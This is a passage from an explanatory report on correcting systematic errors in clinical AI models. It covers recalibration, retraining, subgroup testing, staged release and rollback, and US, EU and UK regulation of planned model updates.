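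Even then, the AI's sensitivity on Philips films was 77%, compared with 94% for the radiologists. These figures come from only 35 cancers, and the team chose the thresholds on the same films it tested them on, which inflates the result. A still lower threshold would find more Philips cancers but also raise more false alarms. An executive of the vendor told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some devices.

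### Recalibrating the probabilities

If a disease has become rarer and nothing else has changed, a short formula corrects the probabilities. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give it in this form, where *r* is the model's probability, *π* is the old prevalence and *π*\* is the new one:

corrected *r* = (*π*\*/*π*)*r* / [(*π*\*/*π*)*r* + ((1 − *π*\*)/(1 − *π*))(1 − *r*)].

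Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 5% and the model gives a patient a probability of 0.30.

1. The evidence for disease shrinks in proportion to the prevalence: (0.05/0.10) × 0.30 = 0.150.
2. The evidence against it grows slightly: (0.95/0.90) × 0.70 = 0.739.
3. The corrected probability is 0.150/(0.150 + 0.739), or about 0.17.

A hospital that treats patients above 0.20 would treat this patient based on the old probability but not the new one. The correction changes every probability between 0 and 1 but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. It requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no training. If something else has changed too, such as the scanner, the formula doesn't apply, and the developer has to fit a new curve from scores to outcomes on recent cases with known diagnoses.

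Kina and Petersen also apply the idea to shortcuts. Suppose that in the training data 75% of films with a chest drain show a collapsed lung, but only 25% of films without one do. A model learns these rates as its starting points, so a score of 0.75 on a film with a drain, or 0.25 on a film without one, reflects only whether there is a drain. If the formula adjusts both groups to a common prevalence of 50%, both scores become 0.50.

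They tested this on 100 films from CheXpert, half of which fitted the shortcut (a collapsed lung with a drain, or neither) and half of which contradicted it. A standard model had an AUROC of 0.995 on the films that fitted and 0.226 on those that didn't. The second figure is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because a model that relies on drains ranks these films backwards. They then recalibrated each group separately, weighting the validation films as if the disease were equally common in both. This changed the AUROC to 0.73 on both kinds of film.

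The model had therefore learned something about collapsed lungs, but the drain had outweighed it. Recalibration can undo part of a shortcut if the hospital knows whether each new film shows the cue, here a drain, and recalibrates films with and without it separately. Performance dropped sharply on the films that fitted the shortcut, although the earlier score on those films had depended heavily on the drain. With another model, built on a large pretrained image network called MedImageInsight, the correction overshot, raising the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.89 on films that contradicted the shortcut and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.73 on those that fitted it.

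### Retraining the last layer

The earlier layers of an image model turn the image into features, such as edges, textures and shapes, and the last layer weighs these features to produce an answer. In last-layer retraining, the developer freezes the earlier layers and refits only the last layer's weights, usually on a small set of cases in which every group is equally common. If films with and without a tube show an effusion equally often, the tube no longer helps to predict an effusion, and its weight should shrink. Since few parameters change, a few hundred cases may be enough.

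In the comparison by Kina and Petersen, retraining the last layer worked less well than recalibration. It raised the standard model's AUROC on the films that contradicted the shortcut from 0.226 to 0.452, which is still worse than guessing. The results varied considerably between training runs, and a test set of 100 films is too small to show which method is better in general. But a developer who plans to retrain the last layer should at least try recalibration too, since it takes fewer resources.

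Last-layer retraining can also adapt a model to a hospital. Subasri and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital on data from two community hospitals, from five academic ones, and from all seven together. They then refitted the last layer on data from the hospital where the model would be used. Training on all seven raised the AUROC by about 0.04 in both kinds of hospital. For community hospitals, initial training on community data alone raised it by 0.05. Refitting to the type of hospital helped everywhere except at one academic hospital, where the best model was one trained without data from a particular other academic hospital. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a category made up largely of palliative care, for which the model's predictions were also worst.

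More data is therefore not always better, even within one city. But the gains are small compared with how much they vary between sites, and a hospital is unlikely to know in advance which partners' data will help.

### Fine-tuning on the affected subgroup

Sometimes the model's early layers lack the features needed for the affected group. A dermatology model trained almost entirely on light skin may never have learned the features of inflammation on dark skin, and reweighting its existing features will not supply them. The developer can then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on images of dark skin and allowing more of its layers to change.

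The main danger of retraining is forgetting, where the model becomes less accurate on cases it used to handle well. Training adjusts parameters to reduce the error on the training cases, and if those cases all come from one group, nothing penalises a loss of accuracy on the others. Severe forgetting is called catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues encountered it when they trained for longer at each update. Their model also began to overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the recent cases that did not hold for later ones. The usual precautions are to mix old cases into the new training set, change the parameters in small steps, and stop training early.

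Even without outright forgetting, fine-tuning can improve a model for one group while making it worse for another. Subasri and colleagues found that the more community-hospital data they used for fine-tuning, the worse the model did at academic hospitals. The chest-tube example shows why such trade-offs are hard to judge from an average. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's sensitivity on the 40 untreated effusions from 30% to 70%, finding 16 more of them, but lowers its specificity on the 760 healthy patients without a tube from 99% to 95%, adding 30 false alarms. Overall accuracy then falls from 94% to 92.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the new model, although most radiologists would probably accept 30 extra false alarms to find 16 more untreated patients.

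### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true answer a low probability. In the chest-tube example, the 40 untreated effusions make up 4% of the films and have correspondingly little influence on the average. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over *θ* the largest of *L*₁(*θ*), *L*₂(*θ*), …, *L*ₖ(*θ*),

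where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *L*ₖ(*θ*) is the average loss in group *k*. The usual procedure repeats four steps:

1. Give each group a weight, at first the same for all.
2. Calculate each group's average loss on the current batch of cases.
3. Multiply each weight by e^(*ηL*ₖ), where *η* is a small number that the developer chooses, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with a high loss gain weight.
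4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

The original chest-tube model did worst on untreated effusions, where it was wrong 70% of the time. Group-robust training would select a model that is wrong on 12% of treated effusions, 20% of untreated ones, 18% of healthy patients with a tube and 10% of healthy patients without one, because its highest error rate in any group is only 20%. That model would be wrong on 11% of all films, compared with 6% for the original. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which the training objective doesn't reflect unless the developer builds it into the loss.

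The method needs a group label on every training case. For the chest-tube model, the label combines the diagnosis with whether the film shows a tube, which gives four groups. The validation cases need the same labels, since the developer uses those cases to decide when to stop training. New patients don't need labels, which is an advantage over recalibrating each group separately. But each further attribute multiplies the number of groups, and with two attributes some groups may contain so few films that the model memorises them.

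These labels are often hard to get. CheXpert has no labels for chest drains, so Kina and Petersen trained a separate model to detect drains from a small labelled subset. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they discarded every film for which its prediction was uncertain. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) adds that medical images contain many possible cues, which often depend on one another and which hospitals record inconsistently.

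Several methods try to work without full labels. Some train the model once, find the cases it gets wrong, and give those cases more weight in a second round. Others use clusters as groups, as Bissoto and colleagues did with the pacemaker films. Boland and colleagues train a "teacher" model on a small, curated subset of the data in which the misleading cue has been balanced out. A "student" model then learns from the full, biased dataset while also being trained to match the teacher's predictions at several layers of the network. In many of their tests on chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans, the student did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data. The method still requires someone to recognise the cue well enough to assemble the clean subset.

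If a group's high loss comes from wrong labels or missing information, group-robust training keeps adding weight to cases the model can't learn from, and the model performs worse on the other groups.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that fairness corrections that worked on a developer's own data often failed at new hospitals. Kina and Petersen cite that work when they describe existing methods against shortcuts as only partly successful, often with some loss of overall accuracy and with results that vary between datasets. Partly in response to these problems, their own method corrects the network's output and leaves the network unchanged. It has not yet been shown to work better at hospitals other than those that supplied its data.

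### Full retraining

Some faults require training a new model. If the old model predicts the wrong target, as with the program that predicted cost instead of need, all its layers have been trained to predict that target. Changing the type of model or the set of inputs also requires training from scratch.

Epic, a US company whose record systems many hospitals use, replaced its sepsis model in this way. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, released in 2018, used the same coefficients at every hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers found 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. One of them explained that the model had learned to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it, although they sometimes miss it. In 2022 Epic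 released a second version, with a more flexible type of model that each hospital group can tune on its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new model locally. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed known design problems.

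Hospitals also still needed local thresholds after local tuning. The score at which the new model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained and tested a sepsis model on its own patients. Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its training settings. The hospitals matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. They ran it for almost six months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85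 for two other official definitions. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for the training definition, the model detected 82% of cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its scores were also not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants to use the scores as risks would have to recalibrate them even after training the model on its own patients.

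Retraining can't make up for missing information. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) took models from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, for suspected appendicitis in children and tested them on 301 patients in Düsseldorf. For diagnosis, the AUROC of their most consistent model fell from 0.96 to 0.85. After they retrained it on all the Regensburg patients and 80% of the Düsseldorf patients, its AUROC on the remaining patients was only 0.87. For predicting complications, the AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.75, and it stayed at 0.75 after retraining.

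The test group had only about 60 patients, so the study could have missed a somewhat larger gain. But the records also differed in ways that more training would not fix. Among patients with a recorded result, ultrasound had shown the appendix in 64.5% of those in Regensburg and 24.3% of those in Düsseldorf, and the Düsseldorf records had no information on blood flow in the appendix. Better ultrasound records might improve such a model more than further training would.

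### How often to retrain

A single correction won't last when patients and clinical practice keep changing. Two studies from Perth, Western Australia, tested regular retraining of models that predict whether the hospital will admit a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. The hospital adds up the probabilities to forecast how many beds it will need.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed five years of records from a children's hospital and compared nine retraining schedules, from weekly to every three years, against no retraining. The full dataset held 409,307 visits, and on average about 38 children a day needed a bed.

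| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing. Without retraining, the error reached 10.6 beds a day in 2024 because the model increasingly underestimated admissions among high-risk children. Monitoring the AUROC would have given little warning, because it was the same with retraining every three years as with weekly retraining, even though the three-year schedule more than doubled the bed error.

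The second study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), used data from a general hospital. The team trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The average error was 7.4 beds a day without retraining, 4.0 with retraining every six months and 4.5 with retraining every three months. The difference between the two schedules was not significant. The error rose over the years even with retraining, possibly because each round used all the earlier records, so recent changes made up only a small part of the data.

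Both simulations show that an admission model's predictions get worse within a few years. They are less informative about systematic errors in diagnosis, because the bed error is summed over all patients, so overestimated probabilities for one group can cancel underestimated ones for another. Most of the decline was in calibration, so monthly recalibration might have corrected much of it with less effort than retraining, but neither study tried recalibration on its own.

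A hospital can also retrain a model when the data change instead of on a fixed schedule. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, Subasri and colleagues updated a model whenever their shift detector found a change, and this worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings used the latest 60 days of data, and using all patients worked better than using only those the model had predicted correctly. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is implausible because the unchanged model would then have performed close to chance or worse.

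The best schedule for updating a model depends on how quickly outcomes become known. For a model that predicts admission, the outcome is known within hours, whereas cancers missed by a breast-screening model may take years to appear. Each new version also needs testing before release, so monthly updates are realistic only if much of that testing is automatic.

### New shortcuts from new data

Data collected to remove one shortcut can introduce another. Suppose most of the added films of untreated effusions come from one clinic, whose X-ray machine prints a small tag in the corner. If the developer adds few healthy films from that clinic, the tag will be correlated with effusion, and the model can learn to look for it. The model's sensitivity on untreated effusions would then rise in tests that use films from that clinic, but fall back at hospitals whose films lack the tag.

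The developer can guard against this by collecting healthy and diseased cases from the same source in similar proportions, and by reserving films from at least one other hospital for testing. The developer can also repeat the check from the previous section by erasing the tag and comparing the model's answers with and without it.

### When the model changes its own training data

Once a model is in use, it influences treatment, which affects the outcomes that later serve as labels. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to spare patients who have little time left the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital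 stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and all of them received radiotherapy under the old policy. After six months, 70 of those with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing ones were alive, and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast-growing tumours do. The model's apparent performance improves, with its AUROC rising to 0.70, even though 20 more patients have died.

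If the developer retrains on the new records, the model will learn that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 30% chance of survival and will advise against treatment more confidently. The records don't show that these patients would have lived longer with radiotherapy.

A model that helps patients can look less accurate as a result. Suppose a sepsis alarm leads doctors to give antibiotics early, and many of the flagged patients recover before they meet the definition of sepsis. The alarms then look false, and the AUROC falls. Retraining on these records would lower the risk the model assigns to the same warning signs, and it would stop raising the alarm for the patients it had been helping.

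Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature to a policy of treating everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, but the warning applies to any monitoring system that retrains a model whenever its accuracy drops. They also show that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it has not changed outcomes and was not useful for the decision.

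A developer can reduce the problem by recording which treatment each patient received and whether the doctor had seen the model's output. Records from before the model came into use, or from wards that don't use it, provide labels it has not influenced, though these records become outdated. A trial that compares patients treated with and without the model gives the most reliable evidence of whether it helps. The problem affects image classifiers less when an independent test confirms the diagnosis, because the model's prediction doesn't change whether, for example, a bone is fractured. They are still affected if the model's output determines who gets the test.

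### Models that the hospital can't retrain

Most hospitals buy their AI, so what they can correct depends on what the vendor lets them see and change. A hospital can often adjust the threshold or recalibrate if the software shows its scores, but not if it shows only "positive" or "negative". Under Epic's arrangement, the vendor sets the design and the hospital supplies the data and runs the training, which most hospitals could not manage without a technical team. A buyer can ask for a contract that includes access to the scores, notice of every new version, and time to test each one on the hospital's own file of known errors.

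A vendor's update may fix a different problem from the one the hospital has. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a mammography product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of 737 cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade would have done little for a hospital that had complained about missing those cancers.

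A model's answers can also be corrected afterwards, without opening up the model. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, did this with two small additional models that use only the probabilities the main model gives to each diagnosis. The first estimates whether the answer is wrong. If so, the second estimates whether the error is dangerous, such as calling a malignant skin lesion benign. If the second model classifies the error as dangerous, the system switches from a benign diagnosis to the most probable malignant one, or the reverse. This removed 34.1% of the dangerous errors on skin images and 12.6% on prostate tissue.

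The method has limits. On prostate tissue, about half of the answers that the first model marked as wrong were right. The switch works in both directions, so it can also turn a correct "malignant" into "benign". Because the additional models receive only probabilities, they are unlikely to detect an error that the main model makes with the same confidence as its correct answers. They would probably miss the untreated effusions that the chest-tube model clears with 96% confidence. To catch these, the hospital would need to give the second model other information, such as whether the film shows a tube.

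General language models are harder still to correct. Many hospitals use them over the internet, through a company that does not share the parameters. The hospital can rewrite the model's instructions, add worked examples, or supply relevant guidelines with each case. These changes are quick, but they depend on what the model can already do. Telling a model to look carefully for a collapsed lung will help only if it can recognise one. A new instruction can also make the model fail on cases it used to get right, so the hospital should test every change on a fixed set of cases that includes both earlier successes and earlier failures. It should repeat the test when the company replaces the model, and stay on a fixed version where the company offers one.

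Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's test, with very high confidence. If a hospital recalibrated that confidence against the actual results, it would drop to around 50%. The model would be no better at finding the disease, but its confidence would no longer be misleading, and a rule that defers uncertain cases would send these films to a radiologist.

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, and some models, including Qwen2.5-VL, have parameters that anyone can download. A hospital with enough labelled cases and engineers can retrain these models itself. The hospital faces the same risks of forgetting and new shortcuts as any other developer, but across a much wider range of tasks, because fine-tuning on X-rays might alter how the model summarises notes or answers questions about drugs. If the hospital uses the model for all of these tasks, it must retest them all.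 Keeping a separate fine-tuned copy for X-rays avoids most of that work.

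## Testing and releasing a retrained model

Retraining can help some patients at the expense of others, so the developer should compare the old and new models on the same new cases and set limits on how much worse results may get for any subgroup. The developer should introduce the new model gradually and be ready to switch back to the old one.

### A fresh test set

The cases that revealed the error pattern are unsuitable for testing the correction. The developer has already used them to identify the weak group and perhaps to choose the correction, so results on them will overstate how well it works.

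Chance alone can make a retrained model appear to have improved. Suppose a model detects 80% of disease in each of 20 groups, and an audit measures each group on 50 diseased cases. The lowest sensitivity measured in any group will, on average, be about 69% by chance. Even without retraining, the model would average 80% on new cases in that group, so a developer who had retrained it before testing those cases might credit the retraining with the difference.

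The developer should set test cases aside before the investigation starts and ensure that no patient appears in both the training set and the test set. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Manufacturers who want to use a test set more than once should also explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. One safeguard is to have a separate team hold the cases and return only summary results.

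Reusing a test set is sometimes a reasonable compromise. Fibresolve is software that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, on CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the manufacturer's staff, tested the software's second version on the same 300 patients as the first. This let the team compare the versions directly, and none of the patients were in the training data. But the developers already knew how the first version had performed on these patients, so the study is weaker evidence than a test on new ones.

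### Comparing the two models case by case

Suppose the developer retrains the chest-tube model with more untreated effusions, then runs both versions on 1,000 new films with the same mix as before.

| Kind of film | Films | Old model correct | New model correct | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, tube (treated) | 160 | 152 | 144 | 4 | 12 |
| Effusion, no tube (untreated) | 40 | 12 | 28 | 17 | 1 |
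| No effusion, tube | 40 | 24 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| No effusion, no tube | 760 | 752 | 748 | 7 | 11 |
| All films | 1,000 | 940 | 950 | 36 | 26 |

Accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, and sensitivity for untreated effusions rises from 30% to 70%. But the new model gets 26 films wrong that the old one got right. Twelve of these show treated effusions, for which sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. A simple measure of compatibility between versions is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, here 914 of 940, or 97.2%.

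The last two columns can also be used to test whether a difference could be due to chance. If the models were equally accurate, newly right and newly wrong films should be about equally common. McNemar's test calculates the probability that a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur. For the overall split of 36 to 26, that probability is about 25%, so the gain in overall accuracy may be luck. It is about 1 in 7,000 for the untreated effusions, which split 17 to 1. For the treated ones, which split 12 to 4, it is about 8%, which is low enough to justify investigating.

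In the Fibresolve study, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The published figures imply that the new version corrected eight of the old version's errors and introduced two, a split that chance would produce about 11% of the time. (The study gives a McNemar probability of 100%, but this seems to compare how often each version gave a positive answer, which was 63 times for both.)

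A radiologist should look at every film that the old model read correctly and the retrained model gets wrong. If the 12 treated effusions turn out to be small ones that the tube partly hides, retraining has replaced one systematic error with another.

### Why an update catches clinicians out

Clinicians who use a model for long enough learn where it fails. Suppose the radiologists have noticed that the old model misses effusions in patients without a tube, so they read all of those patients' films themselves and accept the model's answer for patients with a tube. If the radiologists make no mistakes, they and the old model together get 24 films wrong, with 8 missed effusions and 16 false alarms.

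After the update, the same habit leads to 26 errors (16 missed effusions and 10 false alarms). The model is more accurate on its own, but the combined accuracy of the radiologists and the model has fallen from 97.6% to 97.4%, and together they miss twice as many effusions. Much of the model's improvement is on films the radiologists were already checking, and most of its new misses are on films they had stopped checking.

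The radiologists are unlikely to notice this, because the software looks the same and flags 194 films instead of 188. An announcement that accuracy has improved may make them less careful. They need to know where the new model is worse, preferably with example films. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider running stored patient data through the updated model and telling users about clinically meaningful differences. This would also show radiologists how the update affects patients they know.

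The developer can reduce new errors on cases that the old model got right by adding a penalty for them during training. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on other cases, and it makes sense only if the old model was right for good reasons. For example, a model that recognises a tube instead of the fluid will lose some correct answers when the developer removes that shortcut.

### Limits for each subgroup

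Before testing, the developer and the hospital should agree on how much worse the new model may be in each subgroup. In a non-inferiority test, the new model passes only if the data rule out a decline larger than the agreed limit. When both models read the same *n* cases, the 95% margin of error for the change is approximately

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*,

where *b* is the number of newly wrong cases and *c* the number of newly right ones. For the treated effusions, *b* is 12, *c* is 4 and *n* is 160, so sensitivity has fallen by 5 points with a margin of 4.8. The true decline could be almost 10 points. The new model would fail a limit of 5 points and barely pass a limit of 10.

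The limits should depend on how much harm an error does. A hospital might accept a 10-point decline among patients who already have a tube in exchange for a 40-point gain among untreated patients. The reverse would be much harder to justify.

Fibresolve's manufacturer limited the drop in overall sensitivity and specificity to 10 percentage points, and the new version passed. The limit was generous, since a 10-point loss of sensitivity would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases the first version detected. The test also could not show whether the update had corrected a systematic error. Among patients whose lung function was still good, about a third of the total, both versions detected only 11.8% of fibrosis cases. A developer who retrains a model to help a group on which it performs poorly should therefore require a minimum improvement in that group, as well as limiting declines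 elsewhere.

Formal limits for every subgroup would block almost any update, because small groups have wide margins of error even when performance hasn't changed. A practical solution is to set formal limits for the few groups where errors do the most harm and have experts review the cases in other groups that only the retrained model gets wrong.

Small permitted declines can also add up. If each version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version, which would reveal such a decline.

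### A silent run beside the old model

In a silent run, the hospital sends every incoming case to both models but shows clinicians only the old model's output. Yousef and colleagues explain that this can test the new model's accuracy on current cases, its response times and its compatibility with the hospital's data. It can't show whether clinicians will work faster or make better decisions with the new model, because they never see its output.

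In a silent run on a yes-or-no question, radiologists can count the newly right and newly wrong answers by reviewing only the films on which the two models disagree, because exactly one model is right on each. In the example, that is 62 of the 1,000 films. Radiologists should also review a random sample of the other films, because both models are wrong on 24 of them.

As with an audit, the length of the run depends on the rarest group that matters. With the mix of films in the example, collecting 50 untreated effusions would take 1,250 films.

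### Staged release and rollback

After a successful silent run, the hospital can switch one ward or site to the new model, then extend it to others if nothing goes wrong. It should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, such as a jump in the share of cases flagged or in how often clinicians overrule the model. Monitoring the total number of alarms is not enough, since it hardly changed in the chest-tube example. Staff who move between sites may use both versions in one week, so the screen should show which version produced each result.

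Rollback means returning to the previous version. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, list version control and incident handling among the continuing duties of anyone who runs a clinical prediction tool. For a rollback, the hospital needs:

- the old model, still installed with its own thresholds and routing rules
- written criteria for switching back, and a named person who can order it at any hour
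- a record of which version handled each case, so that staff can find and recheck the affected patients.

The hospital should rehearse switching back to the old model before it needs to. Switching back restores the old systematic error, so the hospital must at the same time reinstate any rule that sent the affected patients' cases to clinicians. The old model may not perform as it did before if the scanners have changed since it was last used. A hospital that uses a vendor's online service may be unable to switch back unless its contract provides for it.

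### US rules for planned updates

In the US, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan can remove this step. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the planned changes without asking again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), updates the 2024 edition. A plan has three parts:

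- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release it.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

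A plan can include retraining on new data to improve performance, support for other makes of scanner, and improvements for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. In one FDA example, software checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Under the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to detect more misplaced tubes and extend it to new X-ray machines. Adding pneumothorax detection would require a new submission, even with the same images and accuracy.

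The manufacturer also has to follow its own protocol. If it used a different reference standard for the diagnosis than the one it planned, it would probably need a new submission. If a new version misses one of the fixed criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release that version.

These conditions make the plans less useful for systematic errors that nobody foresaw. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains shoulder-ultrasound software and wants to state on the label that it works better for some of the children it covers. The plan did not include this change, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. A plan for general retraining might still let a manufacturer correct unexpectedly poor performance in a group of patients, if the protocol's data and tests suit that group.

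In April 2026, the FDA rejected a petition to loosen the rules further by exempting some radiology AI from review before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency suggested manufacturers use change control plans instead.

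### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but counts of how many do differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 (16.7%) for 2024 alone, and Innolitics gives 30 of 295 (10%) for 2025. These two single-year counts total 58 plans, more than Dabek's team found in all three years.

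Inconsistent public records may explain part of the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with a plan by April 2026. For nine of them, the researchers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's database and the device's summary. Twenty-two of the 34 received clearance in 2025, so use of the plans is growing.

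The plans may not do enough to keep clinicians informed. Eglovitch reports that among devices whose plans described how users would learn of changes, 70% used labelling or instructions and 33% used notices in the software. A radiologist who opens the software every day is much more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised manual.

### EU and UK rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to get approval from a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) for changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that MDCG 2020-3, the official guidance on "significant changes", applies only to older devices still on sale under certificates from the previous rules. Those devices can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their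 risk class, but a significant change to their design or purpose ends this permission early.

The AI Act adds a separate test for high-risk AI, which includes medical AI that a notified body must assess. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment are exempt, much as under an FDA plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. "Substantial modification" also doesn't correspond exactly to any term in the device rules, so a manufacturer has to assess each update under both laws.

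The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so a manufacturer planning an update for this period should check which date is in force.

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, jointly published five guiding principles for change control plans. Under these principles, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, but the principles don't exempt an update from review. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still apply, and if a device needed outside certification, its manufacturer generally has to get significant changes assessed too.

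### Time to release and monitoring afterwards

There is little direct evidence on how long updates take. Innolitics reports a median of 142 days to FDA clearance for AI devices in 2025. This figure covers both new products and updates, and excludes the time needed to collect data, retrain the model and test it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that improvements to an authorised product could take years to reach clinics under the earlier rules, but give no data. A change control plan removes the wait for a new FDA decision, but the manufacturer still has to test the retrained model.

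Many new versions of AI devices have received separate authorisation. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations of AI devices by June 2026. Grouping entries with the same manufacturer and product name left 1,195 devices, and later versions of the same product account for part of the difference.

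Even less is known about monitoring after release. None of these studies counts how many hospitals check their models. The review of radiology plans found no continuous performance monitoring or preset retraining triggers in the public summaries, although manufacturers may describe them in confidential documents. The FDA's adverse event database is not a substitute for monitoring because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. A hospital that installs an update therefore can't rely on public reports to show that one group of patients is doing worse, and has to keep measuring that group's results.

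## Choosing a rule for routing cases to clinicians

A hospital that defers cases to clinicians, either permanently or until a corrected model is ready, must decide in advance which ones to defer. A good rule accounts for the clinician's likely errors as well as the AI's, because a deferred case takes up a clinician's time whether or not the answer improves.

### The expected-loss rule

A hospital should defer a case when

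expected loss if the AI decides > expected loss if the clinician decides + cost of the clinician's time.

The expected loss is the harm of each possible error multiplied by its probability, added up over the errors. The chest-tube model from earlier sections clears 780 films without a tube, and 28 of them (3.6%) show an effusion. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed untreated effusion does 20, and a radiologist's reading adds 0.3 to the loss. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of these effusions and raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients.

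1. If the AI decides, the expected loss per film is 0.036 × 20 = 0.72.
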